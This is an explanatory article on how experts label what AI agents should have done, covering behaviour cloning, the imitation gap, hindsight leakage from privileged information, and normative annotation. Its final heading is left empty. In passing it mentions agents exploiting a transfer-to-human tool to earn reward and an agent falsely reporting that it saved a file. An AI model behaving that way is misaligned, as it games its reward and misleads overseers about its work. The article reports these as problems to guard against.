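# How experts label what an AI agent should have done

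## What recorded behaviour leaves out

In expert labelling, someone who knows a field judges what an artificial intelligence (AI) agent should have done in a task. An AI agent is a program that works towards a goal over many steps. It takes in an observation, such as a customer's message or a camera image, acts on it by sending a reply or moving a robot arm, then takes in the result and acts again. Many current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and can use software tools. Developers commonly train agents on records of people or other systems doing the same work. These records show what somebody did, but not whether it was right or whether it would also be right for the agent. Experts add labels to answer those two questions.

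### How an agent learns from a record

The ordered record of what an agent observed and did during one task is a *trajectory*. In symbols,

$$\tau = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, o_T, a_T),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action that followed. In a flight-booking task, $o_1$ might be the passenger's request, $a_1$ a database lookup and $o_2$ the reservation that the database returned. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its next action. In practice it is usually a trained neural network that assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible action $a$ in a situation $s$. (The word has nothing to do with an airline's refund policy, which is a set of written rules.)

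A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or system doing the task, which developers use as an example for the agent to copy. Teleoperation is a common way to collect demonstrations in robotics. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how a person steers the robot with a joystick or keyboard while software stores each situation with the action the person chose.

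*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy to reproduce the actions in demonstrations. The developer cuts the trajectories into $M$ separate pairs of situation and action, treats each pair as a question with its correct answer, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the following quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

Each term shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the recorded action $a_j$, regardless of whether the action was good or what happened afterwards. As Santana puts it, the method assumes that the demonstrator acted optimally.

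Copying experts is appealing partly because it needs no measure of success. Many websites don't provide one. For example, a form can appear to go through without any sign of whether each field was right. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why most language agents learn by copying expert trajectories. Copying more demonstrations can also improve an agent considerably. *ZeroHero* (2026) describes very small agents trained from scratch on increasingly large collections of demonstrations. In WebShop, a simulated online store, they completed between 0.8% and 3.4% of tasks after training on the smallest collection, and between 49.6% and 58% after training on the largest.

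### Situations the record lacks

Skilled performers rarely get into trouble, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from it. A cloned agent that makes a small mistake can reach a situation it has no example of, and over a long task such mistakes can compound. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent learning to book flights on the web. Its demonstrations show successful bookings but not the error message that follows an invalid date, because the demonstrator never entered one. The agent also doesn't learn during training what its own wrong clicks would have led to.

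The way data is collected makes the coverage worse. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent that operates desktop software, observes that data production favours tasks that are easy to set up. This yields many short tasks in a single application, but few long tasks across several applications and few recoveries from error. The resulting agents can be fragile in ways that a success rate does not reveal. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) cites earlier evidence that agents trained on expert trajectories falter after small changes to the interface, possibly because they have learned the interface more than the task.

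More demonstrations help, but less reliably when the task requires judgement. In one *ZeroHero* environment, the agent must decide when a household instruction is ambiguous and what question would clarify it. Extra demonstrations improved results less consistently there than in the shop environment, and when trained on the largest collection, the 50-million-parameter agent succeeded less often (41.0%) than the agent a tenth of its size (51.5%). One possible reason is that a recorded question does not show the uncertainty that prompted it.

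### Records of bad or lucky behaviour

Santana notes that human demonstrators in navigation tasks overshoot turns, hesitate and move jerkily. An agent that copies them perfectly does the same. Logs of ordinary driving are an imperfect standard for much the same reason. In customer service, the lapses are procedural. *Turning Conversations into Workflows* (2025) presents a method for extracting step-by-step procedures from past service conversations, and one of its prompts includes a warning that service agents may not consistently follow their guidelines.

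Keeping only the trajectories that ended well removes many bad examples, but it also keeps those that ended well by accident. *$R^3$* (2026), a study of robots that reason in natural language, gives an example from its own expert-collected data. The expert told the robot to move a blue cube, but the robot pushed a blue moon-shaped block by mistake, which happened to complete the task. A filter on success would keep this trajectory, and a policy trained to copy the expert's instructions would learn to name the cube.

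The trajectory alone is not enough to establish even that a task ended well. In *UI-Mate*, a separate program checks the final state of the computer, because an agent can report that it saved a file when it didn't.

### Right for the person, wrong for the agent

A complete and competent demonstration can still be a poor example if the person giving it had information or authority that the agent will not have. Some of these differences are small and technical. *UI-Mate* found that in recordings of people using a computer, the screenshot stored before a click may already show the cursor on the correct button. A policy trained on such images could learn to rely on the cursor's position, which will not indicate the correct button when the agent works alone. *UI-Mate* therefore replaces that screenshot with an earlier frame.

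Recorded behaviour can also leave out how an organisation works. Routine office tasks depend on templates, naming conventions and habits that users seldom spell out. A recording may show a worker saving a file under a certain name without showing whether the name followed a company rule or was the worker's own choice. *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a test in which an AI developer has to write the operating rules for a support agent, deliberately includes this difficulty. The developer receives company records containing nearly all the rules, but a few further points are known only to a simulated manager, and the records conflict on some others. The company is fictional, so the test does not measure how common the problem is.

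In an invented example, a passenger writes to an airline to cancel an economy ticket she bought nine days ago because her plans have changed. She has no travel insurance, and the flight is going ahead. The airline uses the written rules from the airline domain of *$\tau^2$-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents. Staff may cancel an unflown booking if the passenger made it within the last 24 hours, if the airline has cancelled the flight, if the ticket is business class, or if the passenger's insurance covers the reason. None of these applies. The employee asks her supervisor, who can make exceptions and tells her to go ahead, so she cancels the ticket. The log contains the passenger's message, the reservation lookup, the cancellation command and a confirmation, but not the conversation with the supervisor.

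An agent cloned from this log cannot learn the rule "cancel if a supervisor has approved", because the approval is not among its inputs. It learns a frequency instead. Suppose the logs hold 100 requests that look alike, and that supervisors approved 30 of them. If $p$ is the probability that the policy gives to cancelling, the average loss on these cases is

$$-\left(0.3 \ln p + 0.7 \ln(1-p)\right),$$

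which is smallest at $p = 0.3$. An agent that draws its actions at random from the policy will then cancel about three in ten ineligible tickets, with no connection to whether anyone approved. An agent that always takes the most probable action will refuse all of them, and would cancel all of them if supervisors had approved 60 of the 100. The airline's software would not catch the mistake either, since in *$\tau^2$-Bench* the cancellation tool does not check the rules and leaves that to the agent.

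Real logs would be less uniform, which could make matters worse. If supervisors tend to give in to passengers who plead, training may teach the agent to associate pleading with cancellation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) includes a very similar airline scenario, in which a passenger who wants to cancel because of a social event repeatedly asks for an exception. The agent should check the reservation against the same conditions as before, because insistence does not make a passenger eligible.

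An expert would label the case differently, by writing the *ideal trajectory*, which is the course of action the agent should take given its knowledge, tools and permissions and the norms that apply. The expert would keep the log up to the reservation lookup, then replace the cancellation with a step in which the agent tells the passenger that the ticket does not qualify, explains why, and offers to pass the request to a supervisor. If an approval then arrived in a form the agent could see, cancelling would become the right step. The employee acted properly on what she had heard, but an expert who saw only the log might well think she had broken the rules.

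The offer of a supervisor is the debatable part of that label. The written rules in *$\tau^2$-Bench* require the agent to deny requests that break them, and allow it to transfer a passenger to a human only when it cannot handle the request itself. *EDGEGEN* (2026), which generates difficult cases for tool-using agents, has a stricter-sounding version, in which the agent should deny the ineligible cancellation, give the specific reasons, and not escalate unnecessarily. By contrast, *PersonaChatBench* (2026) contains 71 customer-service cases that the agent must approve or refuse by rule, and in 68 of them the company's rules let the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager. All three sources rule out cancelling on the agent's own authority. Whether to escalate depends on the firm, and supervisors at the invented airline do grant exceptions, so the label should include the offer.

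Writing the standard down doesn't guarantee that it is correct either. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of $\tau^2$-Bench, describes a cleaned set that keeps only 26 of the original 50 tasks. Some tasks were excluded because the answer key called for cancelling flights that the written rules forbid cancelling. The invented employee did the same, but with a supervisor's backing.

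### What an expert can supply

An expert's judgement about an action that was not taken is a *counterfactual label*. It can say whether the action would have been right, how good it would have been, or what it would have led to. Together with milestones for the task as a whole, this gives four kinds of material:

- A **correction** replaces a wrong step in the trajectory with the step the agent should have taken, as when the explanation and the offer of a supervisor replace the cancellation.
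- A **score for an alternative** grades a course of action that the agent could have chosen, so that a bare refusal might earn 6 out of 10 and a refusal with reasons and a referral 9.
- An **outcome estimate** predicts what an untaken action would have led to, for example how likely the passenger would have been to accept a change of date.
- A **list of checkpoints** names the verifiable milestones that any acceptable trajectory must reach, such as locating the reservation and checking the four conditions, and leaves the route between them open.

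### Who the expert is

In this literature, "expert" often refers to a role in the training procedure, whoever or whatever fills it. Santana allows the expert to be a person, a scripted controller or an already trained policy. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of automated driving, the expert is a rule-based program that brakes for a pedestrian after a set reaction delay. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), the annotator of recorded robot demonstrations is OpenAI's model GPT-6-Astra, which is instructed to separate what it saw from what it inferred.

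A *human expert* is a person with professional knowledge of the field who writes or checks labels, and an *expert model* is an AI model that does that job. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how different an expert model can be from a human expert. Its expert is Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized language model that reviews an agent's customer-service and shopping trajectories, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and writes a critique and a corrected action for each incorrect step. In one experiment, the agent being corrected is also Gemma 4 31B. The expert differs from that agent in having *privileged information*, meaning facts that the labeller has and the agent lacks when it acts. Here, that information consists of reference actions and the criteria for grading the task. When the researchers withheld it from the expert, the success rate of three smaller agents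 trained on its labels fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points in the customer-service tasks.

Much of the expertise in that experiment therefore came from whoever wrote the reference answers. A gain from such labels is good evidence that a model can turn an answer key into useful step-by-step teaching, but much weaker evidence about fields without one, where people most want a professional's judgement. Human experts and expert models are also likely to make different errors. A human may be tired or disagree with a colleague, but can know that supervisors at this airline grant exceptions verbally. A model working from a faulty key may repeat its errors in every trajectory it labels.

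Many datasets combine work by people and models, and the label "expert data" does not show which parts came from which. In *ScaleCUA* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), the human experts are people who carried out set tasks on computers and phones, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet annotated the collected data. *UI-Mate* keeps its human annotators' clicks and keystrokes unchanged and uses a teacher model to write the reasoning for them. An agent trained on those records copies a person's actions together with a model's account of why the person took them.

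## Labelling within the agent's knowledge, tools and permissions

An ideal trajectory has to fit what the agent knows and is allowed to do, but the expert who writes it often knows more and has broader permissions. The expert may have read how the case ended, have access to records the agent cannot open, or have the authority to grant exceptions. If a label relies on any of these advantages, it describes something the agent could not have done.

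For observations, this limit has an exact form. Let $s$ be the full situation and $f(s)$ the part of it that the agent has observed so far. Whatever policy $\pi$ the agent learns, it must treat alike any two situations that look alike to it:

$$f(s) = f(s') \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid s').$$

If an expert labels two such situations differently, no amount of training will let the agent follow both labels.

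The available tools can differ even between versions of the same test. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents in τ-bench but removed the tool for transferring a customer to a human, because agents kept exploiting it to earn reward. In that version, the label for the ineligible cancellation would have to leave out the offer of a supervisor, because the agent could not transfer the customer. Permissions need a separate check, because software often allows more than the rules do, as the airline's cancellation tool did.

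### Labels written with hindsight

Suppose a passenger of the same airline has two bookings to Denver, one for Monday and one for Friday. She made both an hour ago, so the written rules allow her to cancel either. She asks the agent to cancel "my Denver flight". The agent cancels the Friday flight, and she replies that she meant Monday. An expert who has read her reply may well replace the wrong step with "cancel the Monday flight". That would have produced the right outcome, but nothing the agent had seen showed which flight she meant, so it should have asked her. An expert who had not read the reply might write the same unusable label after looking up her hotel reservation in a system the agent could not access.

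Researchers have measured the effects of hindsight in expert models, mostly on mathematics problems. They use distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each possible next word. The teacher often sees the solution. According to *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026), such a teacher can favour words that make sense only to someone who knows the solution and do not follow from what the student has written. Robert and Qader (2026) review these methods in *One Symptom, Three Levers* and report that a teacher that has the answer produces fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe", so the student loses the hesitation it needs to explore alternatives. In one study they cover, models trained to reason at length performed up to 17% worse in relative terms.

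A human expert who has read to the end of a log could easily make a similar mistake and leave questions and lookups out of the label, because the expert would learn nothing new from them.

### The imitation gap

The Denver case shows what happens when an agent trains on such labels. Give the agent 1 point for cancelling the right booking and −1 for cancelling the wrong one, and charge 0.1 for asking, because a question takes up the passenger's time. Half of all passengers in this position mean the Monday flight. The expert always knows which flight the passenger means, cancels it at once and scores 1. To the agent, all these cases look the same, and half the labels name Monday and half Friday. A cloned policy therefore learns to cancel each booking with probability 0.5, for an expected score of

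$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0.$$

An agent that asks first scores $1 - 0.1 = 0.9$. More demonstrations from this expert will not teach an agent to ask, because the expert never does.

Asking is not always worthwhile. If a share $p$ of passengers mean the Monday flight, and $p$ is at least 0.5, an agent that always cancels Monday scores $2p - 1$ on average. Asking is better when the penalty for asking is less than $2(1-p)$. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent should cancel Monday without asking if more than 95% of passengers mean Monday.

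Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, gave the problem its name. The *imitation gap* is the difference between the teacher's policy and the policy that a student learns by copying it. They proved that even a student able to represent every policy open to it ends up with an average:

$$\pi^{\text{copy}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right].$$

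For each observation $o$, the student learns the teacher's policy averaged over all the situations $S$ in which the student observes $o$. The cloned airline agent that cancelled three in ten ineligible tickets had learned such an average.

The average can be much worse than what the student could have achieved without a teacher. In one of their examples, the student faces four doors. One gives a reward of 1 but opens only with a fixed code, which the student has to discover by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and the position of the good one changes every time. The teacher knows where it is and always opens it. The student learns to choose among those three doors at random, for an average reward of −2/3, and never tries the code. Further training by trial and error may not fix this, since if the code is long, the student would have to find it by chance.

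In another example, the student must gather information to find a goal at one end of a corridor, because it sees only nearby squares. A sensible student would walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there. The copying student instead steps left or right at random until an end comes into view, because its teacher could see the goal and went left in half the cases and right in the other half.

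Weihs and colleagues propose that the student copy the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's action from its own observations. Elsewhere, the student learns by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning). With automated teachers, this combination outperformed either method alone on a suite of simulated tasks. But it requires a reward signal. In a field without one, the expert has to write the information-gathering step into the label.

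Copying a better-informed expert can also mislead an agent after it has acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) analyses a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so a prize follows every choice in the recordings. If a model trained on these recordings has to play without knowing where the prize is, it will pick a box at random and then predict the prize with certainty, although the true chance is 1/2, because it treats its own random choice as if it came from someone who knew. An airline agent with this flaw would cancel the Friday flight on a guess and then confidently confirm that it had cancelled the one the passenger meant.

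The solution, according to Ortega and colleagues, is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $a$ an action that the agent chose without knowing it, then

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a)) = P(\theta),$$

so acting leaves the agent's belief about $\theta$ unchanged until it sees a result. The calculation requires knowing which facts influenced the expert, and ordinary logs often omit them.

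Neither problem arises if the agent can work out the hidden fact from its own observations. Robert and Qader describe a driving system in which the teacher saw the exact layout of the scene and the student saw only camera images. Copying the teacher worked because the student could recover the layout from the images.

A larger model does not help where the agent cannot do this. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same averaging result for language models, and *DemoPSD* (2026) notes that the mismatch remains regardless of the student's capacity. The hidden information still helps the teacher. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a small model continuing failed attempts at problems reached the correct answer in 77% of cases with the reference solution, 37% without it and 32% with an unrelated solution.

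### Giving the labeller the answer on purpose

The opposing approach gives the labeller privileged information deliberately and restricts how it enters the correction. Choudhury and Sodhi (2025), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, call their version LEAP. The labeller is an expert model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and no human writes corrections. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The developers train a student on demonstrations by behaviour cloning.
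2. The student attempts the training tasks without privileged information.
3. For each failed run, GPT-4o receives the whole trajectory and the hidden facts, and writes an improved reason and action for every step.
4. The developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the student and repeat.

In the household game ALFWorld, GPT-4o's instructions require it to base each reason on what the student had seen and done up to that step, leave out the hidden facts and offer a general principle. It must also choose an action that was available to the student at that step. In one game, the student has to heat a mug and starts looking for it at the toaster. GPT-4o has access to the mug's location, shelf 3, but its correction sends the student to shelf 1 and gives the reason that people commonly keep mugs on shelves or in cabinets.

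The table shows the results for the best student in each setting. The last column gives GPT-4o's own result when it did the tasks without the hidden facts. WebShop figures are average scores out of 100, and the others are success rates.

| Environment | Hidden facts given to GPT-4o | Student | Before | After | GPT-4o unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, unfamiliar games | Object locations and best actions | Llama 3, 8B | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
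| WebShop | Required features, price limit and a suitable product | Llama 3, 8B | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| InterCode, command-line tasks | The correct command | Llama 3.1, 70B | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |
| InterCode, command-line tasks | The correct command | Llama 3.1, 8B | 41.4% | 49.9% | 71.3% |

How the information enters the correction greatly affects the student's success. Choudhury and Sodhi compared five versions of the instructions in ALFWorld, each with one round of training. The student succeeded in 73.1% of games with no hidden facts and 91.0% with the restricted version. When GPT-4o could use and reveal everything, the student succeeded in 5.2%, far below its starting rate. In a typical correction from that version, GPT-4o told the student to go straight to stove burner 4 because it held the kettle. The versions differed in both how much GPT-4o used and how much it revealed, so the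 comparison does not separate the two effects.

Giving GPT-4o the hidden facts was not enough by itself either. A student that learned only from its successful demonstrations, which used the hidden facts without revealing them, succeeded in 42.5% of games. The student had seen no failures to recover from, and might visit the same place repeatedly.

Choudhury and Sodhi also derive a bound that explains the trade-off. After $N$ rounds of training, at least one of the student's policies satisfies

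$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\geq\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H(\pi^E)\,(\epsilon + \gamma_N).$$

Here $J$ is the total reward over $T$ steps and $\pi^E$ is the expert. $H$ measures how much reward a single departure from the expert's action can lose. $\epsilon$ measures how far the expert's actions are from anything the student could choose using its own history, and $\gamma_N$ is the remaining training error. More hidden information improves the expert's performance but also increases $\epsilon$.

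LEAP still involves averaging. In ALFWorld, averaging over many games plausibly teaches the student where household objects tend to be, and a wrong guess wastes only one or two of its 30 steps. The Denver case offers no useful tendency to learn, and guessing wrong cancels someone's flight. Under LEAP's instructions, the labeller could choose a clarifying question if the list of actions included one, but is not told to prefer it.

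Penaloza and colleagues control the teacher through training instead of instructions. Their teacher and student are the same model, except that the teacher also sees information drawn from a stronger agent's successful actions. Training rewards the teacher for completing the task and penalises it for moving away from what the student would do. On retail service and travel planning tasks, this method outperformed the common one of copying a strong agent's full reasoning and then applying reinforcement learning. The method also used no human labels.

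The kind of information also matters. Robert and Qader compared ways of informing a stronger model that taught a weaker one for an examination benchmark. The score was 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged information, 59.5 when it saw the final answer, and 71.3 when it saw hints about the steps. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes a study in which a model could learn from a better-informed copy of itself when the extra information was a rule shared across cases, but not when it was specific to one case. An airline's cancellation rule is shared across cases, while a supervisor's approval of one ticket is specific to that case.

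### Safeguards in driving and computer use

In *Counterfactual VLA*, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model that writes a short plan and, if necessary, criticises and revises it before choosing a path. An expert model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the critiques in the training data. It received the driving model's plan, images from two forward-facing cameras and a second plan that software had extracted from a human driver's actions. The researchers instructed it to rely only on what was visible, to tie each correction to a specific cue such as a traffic light or a pedestrian, and never to reveal that it had seen the human's plan.

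These instructions keep the answer out of the wording, but they cannot ensure that the stated reason is the real one. The driver may have changed lanes because of a car in the mirror that neither camera shows. An expert model that has to justify the change from the images may then cite an irrelevant cue. The selection of scenes does not prevent this, because Peng and colleagues kept scenes in which supplying the human's plan improved the predicted path, whether or not the cameras showed why. Human raters who judge driving manoeuvres with the whole scene in view, like the driver, have information the car lacks.

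Without route information, training on the critiques reduced the average distance between the human's path and the closest of six predicted paths from 0.841 to 0.765. The collision rate fell from 2.24% to 1.91%. Part of the gain came from extra training on difficult scenes, since a model trained on those scenes without the critiques reached 0.791. Averaged over all six predicted paths, that model was more accurate than the one trained with critiques (1.504 against 1.561). No experiment removed the visible-only rule, so its separate effect is unknown.

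*UI-Mate* adds a check after labelling. The teacher model that writes reasoning for recorded human actions receives the same instructions, interaction history and set of possible actions as the agent. Consistency checks then reject reasoning that does not match the recorded action or that leaks knowledge from the annotation. For example, reasoning that justifies a click by what appeared on the next screen should fail. The developers also recheck the screenshots they have replaced, and discard a recording only if they cannot repair it or if traces of the annotation tool remain. The larger version of *UI-Mate* completed 41.0% of tasks on a benchmark of long office tasks, 17.7 percentage points more than the model it started from. That gain reflects the whole training process, including reinforcement learning, so it is weak evidence that the leakage checks help.

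Another option is to limit when hindsight enters the training data. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* describes a method for phone agents in which the teacher also sees the next screenshot. The student learns from the teacher only at steps where the student failed and the teacher found the correct action. This avoids disrupting what the student already does correctly, but a correction can still depend on something the student could not have seen.

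### What may guide the labeller and what may appear in the label

The labeller may use any reliable information, including the outcome, an answer key or a supervisor's private approval. This can help the labeller locate the mistake and rule out corrections that would have failed. The evidence for this benefit comes from expert models, in LEAP and in the tests by Zeng and colleagues, where withholding the answer key made the labels less useful.

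The label itself needs a stricter limit because of the averaging result, whether a person or a model writes the label. The action must be one that the agent could execute and had permission to take. The action and its stated reason may rest only on what the agent had observed by that step and on knowledge that holds across cases, such as a written rule or the usual place for mugs.

To check a label, the expert can imagine a second case that looks the same to the agent but has a different hidden fact. If the label would have to change, it depends on something the agent could not know. The expert should then replace the label with a step that would reveal the fact or, if no such step is available or worth taking, with the action that does best on average across both cases. In the Denver case, the passenger's reply may show the expert that the cancellation was the mistake, but the label should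 be the question "Monday or Friday?"

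## Putting rules, norms and user expectations into the label

An action can be wrong even when the agent has the knowledge, tools and permissions to take it. To rule out such actions, the expert needs a standard, which may be a written rule, a social norm that people take for granted, or the expectations of one user. Somebody has to turn that standard into a question before an annotator can apply it, and the wording of the question affects the answers.

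### Does the feature occur, or does it break the rule?

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. An annotator looking at a photograph could answer a factual question, "is this dog large?", or a normative one, which asks what a rule or norm requires, "does this dog break the rule?" *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that the two answers often differ, even though they should match because the rule depends only on size.

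The researchers wrote four short fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's rules on comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 images or comments. In each of two conditions, 20 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled every item.

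In the factual condition, the workers did not see the code. Worker $i$ marked each of the three features as present (1) or absent (0), and the researchers then derived the verdict:

$$v_i = \max(f_{i1}, f_{i2}, f_{i3}),$$

so that a single feature was enough for a violation. In the normative condition, the workers read the code, judged whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

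The factual condition produced more violation labels under all four codes. On average, the share of workers whose answers amounted to "violation" was up to 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. A gap of that size can reverse a majority. If 11 of 20 people call a dog large but only 8 of 20 say it breaks the rule, the two majorities disagree about whether the dog is allowed. The gap was often widest on items people found hard to classify. Among the disputed meals, 63% received significantly different labels in the two conditions.

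Workers in the normative condition reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the factual group did, so they were not simply excusing features they had noticed. The gap remained when the factual group was told what the judgement was for, such as deciding whether the clothes would suit an office. It also made no difference whether workers in the normative condition gave their verdict before or after listing the features.

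Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm somebody. A short calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a labeller thinks a violation has probability $q$, and regards a false accusation as $k$ times as bad as a missed violation. Answering "violation" then has an expected cost of $k(1-q)$, and answering "no violation" a cost of $q$, so the labeller should accuse only if

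$$q > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from one half to two thirds, so close cases are decided in favour of the accused.

The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. When the researchers tested models against people's direct verdicts, those trained on factual labels were less accurate and flagged more violations where people saw none. Accuracy fell about as much as it does when 20% to 40% of the training labels are corrupted.

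The annotators were crowdworkers applying simple invented codes to single images and comments. Balagopalan and colleagues call for tests with experts, and agent trajectories differ even more from what was tested. Even so, the experiment is a good reason to show annotators the rule and ask for the verdict directly, then ask which facts support it. The gap should matter less for a condition such as "booked within the last 24 hours", which a program can check against a database. A lenient label is not always better. If a missed violation could injure a patient, the guideline should tell annotators which error is worse, so that they do not each choose their own $k$.

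### Norms that nobody has written down

Annotators have no text to apply when a norm is unwritten. *ValueScope* (2024), a study of norms in Reddit communities, trained its annotators and repeatedly revised the definitions to make the judgements less subjective. Context can also overturn a norm that usually holds. For *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), five people judged whether each pictured action was appropriate and explained why. Another worker then checked the explanations, and the researchers dropped labels whose explanations were implausible, such as a claim that reading a book is always great.

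Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, ask for more than a verdict on a given action. Their annotators watch first-person videos of daily life and work out what the person wearing the camera could reasonably do next. The instructions, which philosophers reviewed, have six steps:

1. Watch about five seconds of video leading up to the decision, without sound.
2. List 5 to 10 visible facts that bear on the decision. Annotators must avoid words such as "rude" or "irresponsible", which already contain a verdict, and describe what they can see instead.
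3. Link the facts to reasons for acting. Most reasons fall under one of seven headings: safety, privacy, personal space, politeness, cooperation, clear communication and coordination.
4. Rank each reason by its urgency for the next action, as something the person must, should or may consider.
5. Note any missing facts that could change the decision. Then write at least three reasonable actions and at least one to avoid, with the reasons for and against each.
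6. Watch what the person actually did, and revise the earlier answers only if this changes how the scene should be understood.

This protocol also starts with facts, but it differs from the factual condition of the 2023 experiment in two ways. Annotators know throughout that they are judging conduct, and they choose the actions themselves instead of using a formula to derive them. Having annotators choose the actions is riskier because hindsight can affect the label.

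Asking for the *next* action corrects a common fault in earlier labels, which is that they skip to a later stage of the task. For a clip of a person mowing a lawn, the label in EgoNormia, an earlier multiple-choice dataset built from the same kind of video, was to rake up the clippings. The NORA label is to continue along the current strip, and the alternatives are to slow down near an edge or to turn only at the end of the strip.

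Researchers with experience in machine learning, social science or AI ethics labelled 190 clips, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. Their expertise was therefore in judging norms, and not necessarily in the activities filmed. Two AI models checked their work, and people reviewed the clips on which the checks disagreed. An average clip has about seven facts, five reasons and three reasonable actions. When two people labelled the same clip, they agreed more on the set of reasonable actions (0.81) than on the best one (0.61), which supports listing several. The expert model GPT-5.4 labelled another 1,230 clips. The published data omit the actions to avoid, so developers can use the data to teach an agent which actions are reasonable, but not which tempting ones to reject.

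Li and colleagues then tested 12 AI models on the human-labelled clips. For each clip, they compared a model's actions, facts and supporting reasons with the annotation and combined the three scores:

$$R = (Q_A \cdot Q_F \cdot Q_S)^{1/3}.$$

$Q_A$ measures how well the actions match, $Q_F$ measures how well the facts match, and $Q_S$ measures whether the right facts and reasons support each action. The scores are multiplied, so a very low one pulls the result down even if the others are high. The best model, GPT-5.2, averaged 0.385. Most models scored lowest on actions. They could describe the scene but did not find the range of reasonable things to do.

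People also scored low, so the models' low scores do not mean that they usually behaved badly. When three people each named a next action for 30 of the clips, their answers matched the annotations with an average score of only 0.257. These people had not seen the list of reasonable actions and may not have known the activity. In one of the worst matches, they took a huddle of climbers in a bouldering scene for a group ritual or a game. The lists are also incomplete. A reviewer checked 216 model actions with low or middling scores and credited those that were reasonable but unlisted, or that the scoring software had failed to match. This raised the average match for the models' chosen actions in those clips from 0.371 to 0.448. An agent trained or graded on such labels should therefore not lose credit merely for choosing an action missing from the list.

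### Norms in the middle of a task

In NORA, the annotators and models know they are being asked what would be reasonable, but a working agent usually has only its task. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 550 simulated scenes in which an agent can reach an everyday goal either by following a social norm or by breaking it. For instance, it can get to its destination by using the crosswalk or by cutting across the road. The instruction never mentions the norm, but the scene contains the evidence for it. Every scene comes with a verified sequence of actions that achieves the goal and respects the norm, and this sequence is close to an ideal trajectory.

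Three AI models planned actions for all 550 scenes. With no hint about norms, they achieved the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in 24.7%. For example, they often fetched a shared object without returning it. Naming the general kind of norm, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the exact rule raised it to 63.8%.

Zhao and colleagues also used one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, to compare other kinds of help. The figures are percentages of the 550 scenes.

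| Information added to the task | Goal achieved | Norm followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 21.6 | 19.5 |
| General kind of norm | 78.9 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Exact rule | 74.9 | 70.4 | 59.6 |
| Human description of the relevant facts | 67.5 | 67.1 | 50.2 |
| Five general norms from a large database | 83.6 | 24.5 | 23.1 |
| Hint from a small model trained for the purpose | 74.2 | 50.2 | 46.0 |

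Describing the relevant facts without stating a rule led to almost as much compliance as stating the rule, while general norms from a database hardly helped. The model seems to have learned many of the norms already but failed to apply them until it was given the relevant facts. This supports NORA's practice of recording the deciding facts, since a label that contains only the right action would not point an agent to them. However, the evidence comes from hints given during planning, not from training, and nobody separately checked whether the database norms were relevant.

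Telling agents the exact rule also made them more likely to fail by giving up the goal to follow the norm, or by breaking the norm to reach the goal. Across the three models, these failures rose from 6.8% of trials with no hint to 21.9% with the exact rule. A correction that only adds "wait your turn" may teach an agent to wait and never collect the item, so the correction should also show the rest of the task.

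Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test scenes are synthetic and short, that some of the norms overlap with formal regulations, and that an AI model scored the wording of the agents' messages in four of the eleven types of task. Their five groups of norms are neither complete nor valid in every culture. For example, one task requires giving priority to an elder, but how far that duty extends depends on the place and the people involved. An expert who writes such a norm into a label should record the community it comes from, or the agent may learn a local custom as a universal rule.

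### Labelling what the agent failed to do

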